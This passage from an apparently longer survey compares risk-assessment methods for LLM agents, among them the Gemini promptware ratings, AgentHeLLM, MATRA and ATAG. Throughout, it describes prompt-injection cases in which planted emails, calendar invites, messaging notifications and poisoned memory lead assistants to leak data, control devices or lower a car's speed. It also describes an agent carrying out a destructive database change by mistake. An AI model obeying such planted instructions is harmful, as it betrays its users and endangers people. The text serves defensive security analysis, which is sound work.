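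The new scores are for a much more capable attacker, who has significant expertise in AI (1), a cluster of specialised processors for running AI models (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months to prepare (0). The window of opportunity and user interaction stay at 3 and 2. The total is 7 and the average 1.17, so every class is unlikely. Six scenarios then have medium risk, four low and four very low.

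The boundary for the next likelihood level is 1.2. One extra point on any factor would raise the average to 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 and move all five classes up a level. The study's rating of the assistants would change if the attacker needed somewhat less knowledge of the defences, or a few weeks instead of several months.

The identical scores are hard to justify because the mitigations differ between classes. The study applies all five to automatic agent and app invocation but only chaining prevention to tool misuse, yet it assumes that defeating them takes the same months of work and the same computing equipment in both classes. A cluster of processors could help an attacker search for wording that gets past a filter. It is less clear why an attacker would need one to get past a rule that requires the user's permission, where the obvious weak point is that the user may grant it.

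Phishing scored 0 for user interaction in the first round. The second round rates whole classes, and phishing's class scored 2, so the mitigations seem to have made phishing easier on that factor. Keeping the 0 would lower the average to 0.83.

The study describes Gemini as already having some of the recommended protections when the attacks succeeded: agents shared only their output with the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator started other agents. Chaining prevention adds a new confirmation step, but context isolation as described appears to add nothing.

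The two rounds also seem to be based on different attackers. Less than a day of preparation fits someone who already has a working method, a "follower" in Breier and Hou's terms, while several months fits the first person to find a way past new defences. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from changing the attacker. Once somebody had shared a way around the mitigations, a follower might again need only a laptop, a graduate's skill and less than a day, which would return the likelihood to 2.5 until Google blocked that method.

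Nassi and colleagues based the residual scores on reasoning about what an attacker would need. They do not report attacking a system with all five mitigations, so a rating of "unlikely" is a prediction about an untested design. Breier and Hou would not count a hardware component as resistant on that basis. Applying their rule strictly would leave all the risks at their original levels, which is probably too harsh, since an extra confirmation must stop at least some attacks.

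### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed with the study, Google described the attacks as "theoretical scenarios" but said it had brought forward work already in progress. It introduced user confirmations for sensitive operations, better detection of suspicious links, and a separate classifier model that checks material the assistant reads for malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

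Google's post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), which thanks the three researchers by name, gives more detail. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks so that the model would be more likely to ignore them. It also surrounded outside material with reminders to stick to the user's task, removed suspicious links from replies, and began to notify users when it had blocked something. Deleting a calendar event could now trigger a confirmation request. Google said it aimed to make attacks harder, more expensive and more complex, which in a TARA means lowering attack feasibility without changing the impact.

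These defences only partly overlap with the five in the study. Both sets include user confirmation, but Google's published descriptions do not mention A/B testing. Google also relies heavily on trained classifiers, while the researchers preferred fixed rules for input and output because they considered such rules less vulnerable to manipulation. The residual ratings therefore do not describe the product that people use.

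Google has continued to change the defences. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a central policy engine now controls confirmations, links and the chaining of tools. Google can adjust these rules through settings faster than it can retrain a classifier. Staff and automated systems look for new attacks, and a generator produces variants of each. Google then simulates the attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini.

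Those comparisons are close to the evidence of residual risk that a TARA requires. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini succeed less often than before but gives no success rates, so an outside analyst can't turn the finding into a rating. He also writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and for all. The security expert Bruce Schneier, responding to the Gemini study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), similarly sees no way to block such attacks as a class.

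### Later tests of the defences

Google's fixes blocked Yair's earlier method for triggering Gemini's tools every time he retried it. He then found another route, through messages from ordinary chat applications, and regained almost all the earlier effects. SafeBreach lists controlling windows, boilers and lights, finding the user's location, downloading files and streaming video, but not stealing emails. For the first time, Yair could also change Gemini's long-term memory, set up recurring tasks, and make the assistant invent messages from people the user trusts.

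Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month the original study appeared with its rating of "unlikely". Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published the work in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same months for the report and the fix.

The episode allows a rough check on the assumptions about the attacker. Paganini (2026) reports in *Fake Context Alignment* that Yair spent months on the new attack, which agrees with the score for implementation time. Yair was skilled, with seven years of experience in security research, but he had worked mostly on the Windows operating system, not AI. The other two assumptions fit him less well. He worked out how the defence probably functioned by trial and error with the assistant, without detailed inside knowledge, and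 his account mentions no cluster of processors. Changing only the equipment score, to standard, gives (3 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.5, which is above the boundary for "unlikely".

This check is limited because Yair knew the product unusually well from the first project and was testing Google's defences rather than the five in the study. One success is also weak evidence of how many other people tried and failed.

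The 2025 study represented the whole long-term memory class with one scenario, disinformation, which is why it has the lowest risk of the five classes. Yair later used a recurring task to have Gemini read out the user's recent messages every day. An assessment that included such a scenario would presumably have rated the privacy impact well above negligible.

Another company, Miggo, found that a calendar invitation written in ordinary language could expose details of a user's private meetings. Google had already fixed the flaw when SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported it in January. The 2025 study had included the same outcome, reached through the same entry point. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said that Gemini could still be manipulated despite the changes Google had made after the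 earlier attack. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* calls the text of the attack simple. Simple wording can take a long time to find, but it does not suggest that the attacker needed a cluster of processors.

In both cases, the researchers told Google before they published, and these reports show no sign that criminals used either flaw. The defences have clearly made some attacks harder, but the two cases undermine the idea that a single residual rating, made once, can describe those defences.

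### Later uses of the method

Nassi's next framework, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Schneier also co-wrote, instead divides attacks into seven stages. An attack gets its text into the model's input, overcomes the model's refusals, gathers information, makes itself persistent, receives further commands, spreads, and finally does harm. An attacker may skip or combine stages. The paper covers 36 studies and incidents. According to the abstract, at least 21 attacks pass through four or more stages, although the introduction still gives the number as 15.

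Brodt and colleagues present the stages as a basis for structured risk assessment, and the stages could also show where a defence might interrupt an attack path. But the number of stages doesn't measure harm or difficulty, because an attack with few stages can be both easy and dangerous. They note that if the hidden text contains an instruction the assistant would follow anyway, getting that text into the model's input may be enough. Opening a window is one example, since users ask for it themselves.

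No one appears to have published an assessment that applies the Gemini study's scales to another agent. Apparently no second team has rated the same 14 scenarios either, so nobody knows how far another team's scores would differ from those of the researchers who designed the attacks.

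## How can an agent's assets and attack paths be described?

Nassi and colleagues assessed the Gemini assistants by rating attacks they had chosen themselves, so their TARA cannot show which attacks they overlooked. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to find scenarios. Its framework, AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants), comes from BMW Group Research and the Technical University of Munich. It gives analysts a list of assets to protect and a method of searching for attack paths.

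The framework is for in-car voice assistants that use language models, which BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz already offer. Stappen and colleagues worry most about assistants that exchange messages with other companies' agents, for example to reserve a restaurant table. Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard format for such messages, can authenticate the sender, but the receiving agent has to check the content. The protocol gives the model no way to distinguish the driver's instructions from another agent's.

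### The complaint about existing threat lists

Stappen and colleagues developed AgentHeLLM because they found two existing resources inadequate for cars. One is a list of agent threats from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The list had 15 entries when it first appeared in February 2025, and the December 2025 version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), has 17. Each entry describes a threat and gives countermeasures. In OWASP's example of memory poisoning, a planted pricing rule makes a travel-booking agent treat charter flights as free. Developers identify the threats that apply to their system by answering questions such as whether the agent relies on stored memory.

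The other resource is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Ken Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, data, agent software, infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. Each layer has its own list of threats. Analysts also look for attacks that cross layers, assess the likelihood and impact of each threat, and plan countermeasures. Huang doesn't define the levels of likelihood or impact.

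Stappen and colleagues complain that OWASP's list and Huang's MAESTRO both mix what an attacker does with what the victim loses. "Tool misuse" in OWASP's list, for instance, describes a method but not whether the result is a privacy breach, interference with the vehicle or a loss of service. One method can also cause several kinds of harm. Poisoned memory could reveal the driver's location, frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations. Engineers who work through such a list therefore can't tell whether they have considered every asset or every attack path. Stappen and colleagues also object that Huang designed MAESTRO for business software, where a fault is less likely to injure someone.

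The complaint has merit, although they describe OWASP's list inaccurately. They say it has ten categories, including "Sensitive Information Disclosure", but neither version has ten entries or an entry with that name. "Misaligned and deceptive behaviors" is a better example of the mixing. In its summary table, OWASP attributes this threat to agents that develop harmful strategies without direct malicious input, but in the longer description it attributes the threat partly to attackers who use prompt injection. The entry therefore covers both a malfunction and an attack, which carmakers analyse separately.

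Neither OWASP nor Huang appears to have replied directly. OWASP had already explained in December 2025 that its list follows no particular methodology because methodologies can deter newcomers. It advises readers to choose one that suits their organisation and points out what MAESTRO adds for agents. This is a reasonable defence if developers use the list as a reminder during a fuller analysis. But OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) presents the list as a "master agentic threat taxonomy", which encourages people to rely on it as more than a reminder.

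More recent work with MAESTRO does list assets separately. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that scans an agent's source code. In one example, the tool found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, and traced a path from the user's input through the model to tools that can run commands. In an open-source playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, analysts list the assets in one phase and identify threats in the next. The playbook's *Changelog* (2026) dates its first release to 13 February 2026, eight days after AgentHeLLM, but does not list AgentHeLLM as a source document. The assets in both cases are technical, such as databases, passwords and the agent's standing instructions, so this work answers only half of the complaint.

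*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) had already applied MAESTRO to messages between agents in April 2025, using the same protocol. The playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* adds false information planted through A2A messages, which it identifies as missing from OWASP's original 15 threats.

### Assets as things people value

AgentHeLLM starts from the possible victims and asks what each could lose. It has four groups:

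- the primary users, meaning the driver and passengers
- people and organisations that the assistant can contact in the user's name
- other road users and infrastructure
- the carmaker and its service providers

Stappen and colleagues work out detailed categories only for the primary users, because they expect harm to spread from them to others. For example, a distracted driver may hit a pedestrian, and a misbehaving assistant may damage the carmaker's reputation. They derive seven categories from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Privacy, for instance, corresponds to Article 12. The table gives one of their examples for each category, next to the closest of the four impact categories in ISO/SAE 21434. AgentHeLLM does not make this comparison.

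| AgentHeLLM category | Example of harm | Closest category in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant bombards the driver with questions on a fast road | Safety |
| Mental and emotional well-being | A false warning of engine failure frightens the driver | None |
| Privacy and personal data | A planted rule makes the assistant send out the car's location | Privacy |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Manipulated sources steer the driver towards certain products or unsafe routes | None |
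| Material and economic resources | Heating or air conditioning at full power drains the battery | Financial or operational |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues | Partly privacy |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks relatives for money in the driver's name | None for the driver, financial for the relatives |

The additional categories suit an assistant that talks. AgentHeLLM has a separate category for distress, whereas Nassi and colleagues had to broaden "safety" to cover it. The first example also shows how speech can become physically dangerous. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction.

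However, AgentHeLLM's seven categories leave out one of the standard's four, operational harm. If an attack stops the windows from responding but nobody gets hurt or loses money, an analyst has no obvious place to record it. In the example of the relatives, the driver loses trust but the relatives lose the money, so a complete analysis would also need to apply similar categories to victims other than the driver.

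"Asset" also has a different meaning here. In the standard, assets are objects such as braking commands, whereas the seven categories are closer to kinds of harm. It makes little sense, for example, to ask about the confidentiality of a driver's health. Analysts could use the categories as a checklist for writing damage scenarios, but they would still have to list the things an attacker could interfere with, such as the assistant's memory, the contact list and the window controls. Without that list, they could not trace a harm back to the part that needs protection.

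Stappen and colleagues order the categories by severity in a car, with well-being above privacy. This order can't replace impact ratings, because severity depends on the scenario. A false engine warning may only annoy the driver, while a leaked location could put someone in danger from a violent former partner.

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), another group at the Technical University of Munich, have since reused the categories in *CyberLLM* to label flaws that their system finds in automotive software. One of their rules assigns the category "material and economic resources" to flaws that let an attacker run commands, but such an attacker might equally steal location data or endanger the driver. Giving a technique one fixed category brings back the mixing that AgentHeLLM is supposed to prevent.

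### A graph of actors and data sources

To find attack paths, analysts draw the system as a graph, a diagram of points and the links between them. Each point is either an actor or a data source. Actors process information and produce something in response, like the car's assistant, an outside agent or the driver. Data sources only store information, like a calendar, an inbox or the assistant's long-term memory. There are four kinds of link:

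- **Read:** an actor retrieves information from a data source.
- **Write:** an actor stores information in a data source.
- **Communicate:** an actor starts a conversation with another actor.
- **Respond:** an actor answers in a conversation that the other actor has started.

Whether an agent can start communication or only respond affects what an attacker can do. If a restaurant's booking agent can only respond, an attacker who controls it has to wait for the car's assistant to make contact, or find a way to make it do so.

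People are also actors, so an attack path can include the driver. In one of Stappen and colleagues' examples, a manipulated WhatsApp message persuades the driver to give the assistant a harmful command. Checking the speaker's identity would not help, because the driver is authorized to give the command.

Lautenbach and colleagues used attack trees to trace attacks on the truck. MATRA, a method from outside the car industry, also uses them. A graph can more easily represent a path that returns to the same point than a tree can, for example when an assistant saves false information to its memory and reads it again days later.

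### Poison paths and trigger paths

Content that an attacker has planted has no effect until an agent reads it, so Stappen and colleagues describe two paths for each attack. The poison path is the route by which harmful content reaches the victim. The trigger path consists of the actions that make an agent read that content or open the conversation through which it arrives.

They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and documents. According to Willison (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by June. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), describes it as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It was scored 9.3 out of 10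 for severity. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously, and customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

The poison path in EchoLeak is an email to the victim's inbox. The trigger path is an ordinary question from the user that causes Copilot to retrieve the email along with genuine documents. In the graph, the attacker writes to the inbox, the user communicates with Copilot, and Copilot reads the inbox. The user's question is harmless in itself, and the email has no effect until Copilot reads it.

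The trigger path shows that EchoLeak needs somebody to ask Copilot a question, though the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The Hacker News calls it a "zero-click" flaw that needs no user interaction. Nassi and colleagues, who rated user interaction, called a similar situation a "½-click" attack. An analyst who also rates user interaction needs to know about the question, which the "zero-click" label leaves out.

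Other descriptions of EchoLeak also omit the trigger. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection, while Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* uses the broader category of injection. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a shorter list that OWASP published alongside its updated threat list, uses EchoLeak as the example of "agent goal hijack". These labels all describe the method, which helps people group similar flaws but doesn't give an analyst enough to reconstruct the attack path.

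The two paths still leave out part of a data theft. Willison describes a system as vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious content, and a way to send data out. Stappen and colleagues' poison path runs from the attacker to the victim, so it doesn't cover the stolen data's route back. An analyst should draw this route too, because blocking it could prevent the theft even if Copilot reads the email and follows its instructions.

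A trigger path can itself be an attack. Suppose an attacker's message plants false information in an assistant's memory, which the assistant consults only when a certain topic comes up. The attacker might then send a second message to raise that topic. Stappen and colleagues call this an "attack within an attack". Both messages travel through the same kinds of links, so the same graph can represent them.

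### Costs and the two-level search

Each step of an attack path has up to three parts. The attacker must move the harmful content forward, which Stappen and colleagues call pushing the poison. Before that, the attacker may need an activation trigger, which gets another actor to open a conversation. Afterwards, a consumption trigger may be necessary to get an actor to read what the attacker has stored. The cost of a step is the sum of these parts:

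Cost(step) = Cost(push) + Cost(activation trigger) + Cost(consumption trigger)

The activation cost is zero if the conversation is already open. The consumption trigger costs 1 if the agent automatically monitors the data source. Otherwise, its cost depends on how many actions the attacker needs to make the agent read the source. If a push also costs 1 and the conversation is already open, planting content in a monitored inbox costs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If the inbox is not monitored and the attacker needs two further actions, the cost is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

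Stappen and colleagues have built an open-source tool that searches the graph on two levels. The main search looks for the lowest-cost poison path using A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising routes first by estimating the remaining cost. Whenever a step needs a trigger, a second search finds the shortest chain of actions that provides it, and the main search adds the cost of that chain to the cost of the step. The second search is breadth-first, so it tries shorter chains before longer ones, which is sufficient because every trigger action has a cost of 1. The tool displays the paths it finds in order of cost and numbers the actions in each.

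Paths may revisit a point, so the tool can find attacks that persist in memory. A cost limit stops the search from looping forever.

The cost formula fits EchoLeak less well than the path description does. People ask Copilot questions anyway, so the attacker can wait, which takes no effort. But the search looks for actions that force the agent to read the email and adds their cost. Stappen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say the tool can't handle cases where a victim takes in the poison unprompted, such as regular checks for new email. That conflicts with their description of the formula, where they use the same kind of email check as their example of automatic monitoring.

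### Paths without ratings

The cost essentially counts actions and doesn't measure attack feasibility. Stappen and colleagues state that the model treats every link as equally exploitable, although prompt injection is harder against a well-protected agent. A two-action path through a heavily guarded assistant therefore ranks ahead of a five-action path through unprotected agents, even if the guards stop nearly every attempt. EVITA, by contrast, rates a sequence of necessary steps by its least feasible step.

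A protective measure therefore changes the result only if it adds or removes something in the graph. Cutting the link between the email agent and the window controls would eliminate some paths. Google's classifiers leave all the links in place, so the graph would be the same with or without them. For future work, Stappen and colleagues suggest adding estimates of how hard each injection is, probabilities for content that agents read unprompted, and comparisons with and without countermeasures.

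AgentHeLLM also assumes a fixed architecture. If an assistant discovers a new booking agent during a journey, it adds links that are missing from the analyst's graph. Even in a fixed system, the search can only find paths along links the analyst has included. The thieves who stole Ian Tabor's RAV4 reached the CAN bus through a headlamp's wiring, and a graph without that connection would not have revealed the attack.

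Stappen and colleagues have not tested the framework on production systems. They also haven't compared analysts who use it with analysts who use OWASP's list, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people find more scenarios. The framework could help analysts identify damage scenarios, threat scenarios and attack paths in a TARA, but they would need another source for the impact and feasibility ratings, and therefore for the risk values.

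### Ratings for agentic vehicles

In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) do provide ratings. Two months before AgentHeLLM appeared, they applied OWASP's 15 original threats to a proposed design for cars in which AI agents influence the driving. Like Stappen and colleagues, they argue that automotive standards assume deterministic parts, which always react to the same input in the same way.

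Their design has two agents. The Personal Agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and summarises what the user wants. The Driving Strategy Agent combines this summary with information about traffic and the surroundings, and proposes actions such as changing lanes. Neither agent controls the brakes or steering directly. A safety check first tests every proposal against fixed rules on matters such as distance from obstacles, acceleration and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, send it back for revision or substitute a more cautious action. The check contains no language model, so an attacker can't make it break a rule by giving it instructions.

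Eslami and Yu rate each threat on four dimensions: its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals. Each rating is low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). They add the four ratings and call a total of 4–7 low, 8–10 medium, 11–13 high and 14–16 critical. They rate the threats for human-driven and autonomous cars, each at three levels of agency, meaning how independently the agents can plan and act. The table shows four of the 15 threats, with the totals as published.

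| Threat | Human-driven: low, medium, high agency | Autonomous: low, medium, high agency |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4, 9, 12 | 7, 12, 15 |
| Unexpected code execution | 6, 10, 13 | 10, 14, 16 |
| Manipulation of the user | 7, 11, 12 | 7, 11, 12 |
| Overwhelming the human supervisor | 4, 8, 8 | 4, 7, 7 |

In an autonomous car with high agency, ten of the 15 threats are critical, four are high and one is low. Eslami and Yu's scores contradict their conclusion that autonomous driving makes every threat worse. User manipulation scores the same in autonomous and non-autonomous cars, and overwhelming the supervisor scores slightly lower in autonomous cars at medium and high agency.

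Two totals are also wrong. The ratings for code execution in a human-driven car with high agency add up to 14, which would make it the only critical threat in that setting. The ratings for memory poisoning in an autonomous car with low agency add up to 6, but the correction doesn't change its band.

More seriously, the total is not a risk value in the TARA sense, because none of the four dimensions measures how much effort an attack takes. Adding the ratings also lets a low rating on one dimension offset a high rating on another. For example, a threat that causes a crash can be critical to safety but brief and easy to notice. If it is also unrelated to the system's goals, it would score 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is low.

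Eslami and Yu also describe four attack chains. In one, an attacker plants false preferences in the Personal Agent's memory, which gradually distorts the agent's understanding of what the user wants. The Driving Strategy Agent then plans for the wrong goal, and its plans pass the safety check because they don't break any physical rules. Another chain starts with a manipulated road sign or a false sensor reading, neither of which AgentHeLLM's examples cover.

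These chains support Stappen and colleagues' complaint about OWASP's list, which gives memory poisoning, distorted intent and misaligned behaviour separate severity scores even though they are three stages of the same chain. In a TARA, the stages would belong to one attack path, and analysts would rate the harm at the end of that path.

Eslami and Yu tested two attacks with the language model Llama 3.1. In the first, they placed a false note about a minor fault in the Personal Agent's memory. Across eight driving scenarios, the target speed fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In the second, a false message from roadside equipment reduced the target speed in four scenarios, in one case from about 90 to 36 km/h. The safety check approved all the lower speeds as physically safe.

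That judgement is questionable, since a car at 36 km/h among much faster traffic could cause a collision. Lautenbach and colleagues counted injuries among the possible effects of a truck slowing down needlessly. The fixed rules had an upper limit for danger but apparently didn't treat driving too slowly as a hazard. The experiments show that false information can pass through both agents and the check in this design. Eslami and Yu used one model and few scenarios, and they leave tests in driving simulators and prototypes to future work.

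## How do risk methods from outside the car industry handle agents?

Stappen and colleagues' tool finds attack paths but doesn't rate them, and Eslami and Yu's ratings leave out the effort an attack takes. Several methods from general IT security both trace attack paths and rate them. One of the most complete is MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), which Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (May 2026) demonstrate on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

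### The US guide behind MATRA

MATRA builds on NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which advises US federal agencies on their information systems. The guide treats risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Like ISO/SAE 21434, it leaves the choice of scales and techniques to the organisation. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements, because they depend on the data, the method and the assessors' skill. The guide has a wider scope than a TARA because it covers human and machine errors as well as deliberate attacks.

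An assessment with MATRA has four stages:

- **System analysis:** Analysts draw a data flow diagram from the documentation, source code and settings, and use it to list the assets.
- **Impact assessment:** They select threat sources that have a motive and a way in. The system's owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means a quick recovery, and "high" means major losses with a long or impossible recovery.
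- **Attack trees:** Each serious harm, called an impact scenario, goes at the top of a tree. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving them, and the concrete routes (called vectors) that this system offers. Analysts take the techniques from public catalogues such as OWASP's.
- **Risk scoring:** Analysts rate the likelihood of each vector and combine the ratings into a risk for the whole scenario.

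### How the scores combine

A lookup table combines two ratings into a likelihood for each vector. "Capability fit" compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. "Residual success" is how likely the vector is to work despite existing controls.

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
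| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, analysts use the most likely vector, just as a TARA normally uses the most feasible path. Across the objectives, they use the lowest of these values, as EVITA does for steps that are all necessary:

Scenario likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the maximum vector likelihood

The final risk matrix is equivalent to scoring low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying likelihood by impact. The possible risk scores are therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A high-impact scenario scores at least 3, however good the controls are.

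### Customer data theft in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands, work with files, browse the web, send messages and store long-term memories. Van hamme and colleagues model a developer who runs an online booking business and gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent also answers customers' emails and has full access to the live database. The researchers list seven assets and nine impact scenarios, and rate eight of the scenarios as high impact. The scores are expert judgements about this modelled business and don't come from attacks on a running system.

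| Scenario and source | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen by a malicious customer | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, recipient allow-list and cleaned output | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded by a competitor | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
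| Booking records corrupted by accident | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Low | High | 3 |

In the data theft scenario, a customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The attacker has to change what the agent does and get the data out. Without controls, both have a high likelihood, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

The agent runs commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Without a network connection, those commands can't send data out. But the email tool and the Telegram connection run outside the sandbox, and a Telegram reply can leak data through web content that the app loads automatically. Because at least one easy way to get the data out remains, the likelihood stays high and the risk stays at 9.

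Van hamme and colleagues supplement this score with a view of the full attack surface, which includes every feasible vector. The sandbox helps in that view because it blocks some of those vectors. An analyst who looked only at the score might conclude that the sandbox was useless and remove it.

To reduce the risk to 3, the developer also has to restrict which addresses the agent can email and remove suspicious links from its replies. The likelihood that an attacker gets data out then falls to low, though the likelihood of manipulating the agent remains high. Van hamme and colleagues prefer controls that, like the Jeep's speed check, limit what a manipulated agent can do.

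The allow-list may be less effective than the score suggests. The agent has to reply to customers, and the attacker is a customer, so a list that includes all customers would also include the attacker. Leaving customers off the list would stop the agent from doing part of its job. The developer could require approval for each reply, but that would be a different control with its own weaknesses.

The lookup table also limits how far controls can lower the risk. If a vector is easy for the attacker, its capability fit is high, and even excellent controls can lower its likelihood only to moderate. The malicious customer has low capability, so the risk of theft can fall to 3 only if every way of getting the data out requires at least moderate skill. The competitor has moderate capability, so the risk of the overload scenario can fall to 3 only if making the agent run a very slow database query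 requires high skill. A high skill rating would be surprising here, and with a lower rating the risk could not fall below 6.

### Accidents that need no attacker

In the third scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings must be unpaid. Paying customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the revenue report is wrong.

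Van hamme and colleagues include such accidents because OpenClaw carries out tool calls without asking for confirmation. They argue that in most traditional systems, damage to data on this scale would require an attacker. With an agent, one misunderstanding by the language model can be enough. Carmakers would leave a malfunction to their functional safety department, but many agent developers presumably have no such department, so an assessment limited to attackers could miss the problem.

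Capability fit doesn't apply to an accident, so analysts instead rate how likely the mistake is. Van hamme and colleagues rate this as moderate. The agent can write to the database freely, so nothing stops a mistaken command, and the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only database role would reduce the risk to 3 by preventing the agent from changing any records, but it would also prevent the agent from carrying out the developer's request. In automotive terms, this is close to avoiding the risk by giving up the feature. A less drastic alternative is to have a person check each change before it becomes permanent.

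The score of 6 is uncertain because it depends on two scoring choices. First, MATRA takes the highest impact rating across all threat sources, so the scenario uses the high rating for deliberate damage to the database, although the impact table rates accidental damage as moderate. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4 without controls and 2 with the read-only role. Second, a special rule for accidents caps the likelihood at the chance of the mistake. The normal lookup table would turn a moderate chance and high residual success into a high likelihood, for a risk of 9. Rating accidents and attacks on one scale makes them easy to compare, but the reliability of the comparison depends on these choices.

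### Attack trees with CVSS scores

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assess a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. They draw an attack tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to the system. They rate the steps with the CVSS exploitability formula, which also appears in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434. Like Van hamme and colleagues, they use the rating of the easiest step where the attacker has alternatives, and of the hardest where every step is necessary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), another healthcare case study, also rates a risk by its most plausible path.

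Nagaraja and Bahsi cite research by Bahar and Wazan showing that CVSS scores vary too little when analysts rate attacks on language models in isolation. They argue that complete attack paths differ more, because an attacker may first have to steal a login or intercept a connection. For each step, they use the CVSS values of a similar, publicly documented software flaw. If there is none, they choose values by analogy, so the scores again depend on expert judgement.

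Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for connecting the steps of an attack can make a system look safer than it is. The final step counts as complex if at least half of the ways to prepare for it are complex. They call it conservative to count a tie as complex, but higher complexity lowers the exploitability score. In their example, an attacker has two easy ways to prepare, and the defenders make one of them harder. With the standard CVSS values, the exploitability of the final step then falls from about 2.8 to 1.6, although the attacker can still use the easy way.

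More usefully, they assign each control a cost score from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, infrastructure, maintenance and inconvenience to users. Engineers can then compare sets of controls by cost and by how much they would reduce exploitability.

### Multiplying risks along a path

In June 2025, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues introduced *ATAG* (AI-agent Application Threat Assessment with Attack Graphs), a method for applications in which several agents work together. It relies on published success rates. Analysts list facts about the agents, their language models, their connections and their missing safeguards, and write rules for what an attacker can achieve when certain facts are true. MulVAL, an established program for analysing network security, combines the facts and rules into a graph of possible attacks.

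One case study is a trip planner with three agents, which choose a city, research it and write an itinerary. An attacker gets the first agent to recommend a malicious website. The second agent reads the site and passes false information to the third, which sends the traveller to a dangerous place. The other case study is an email responder that leaks information from the user's inbox.

To score a path, ATAG multiplies the risks of the conditions that each step depends on, together with a value for the rule itself, and carries the result forward to the next step. In simplified form:

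Path risk = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the risks along the path. If two steps each succeed 64% of the time, the path risk is 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41. Using only the hardest step's risk, as Van hamme and colleagues do, would give 0.64. Multiplication accounts for the greater number of opportunities to fail in a longer chain.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the correct probability only if each rate applies to the situation in which its step occurs. All the agents in both case studies use the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. If hidden text works on one agent, it may be more likely to work on the next, and multiplying the average success rates would then underestimate the risk. An attacker can also try again, which increases the chance that an attack eventually succeeds.

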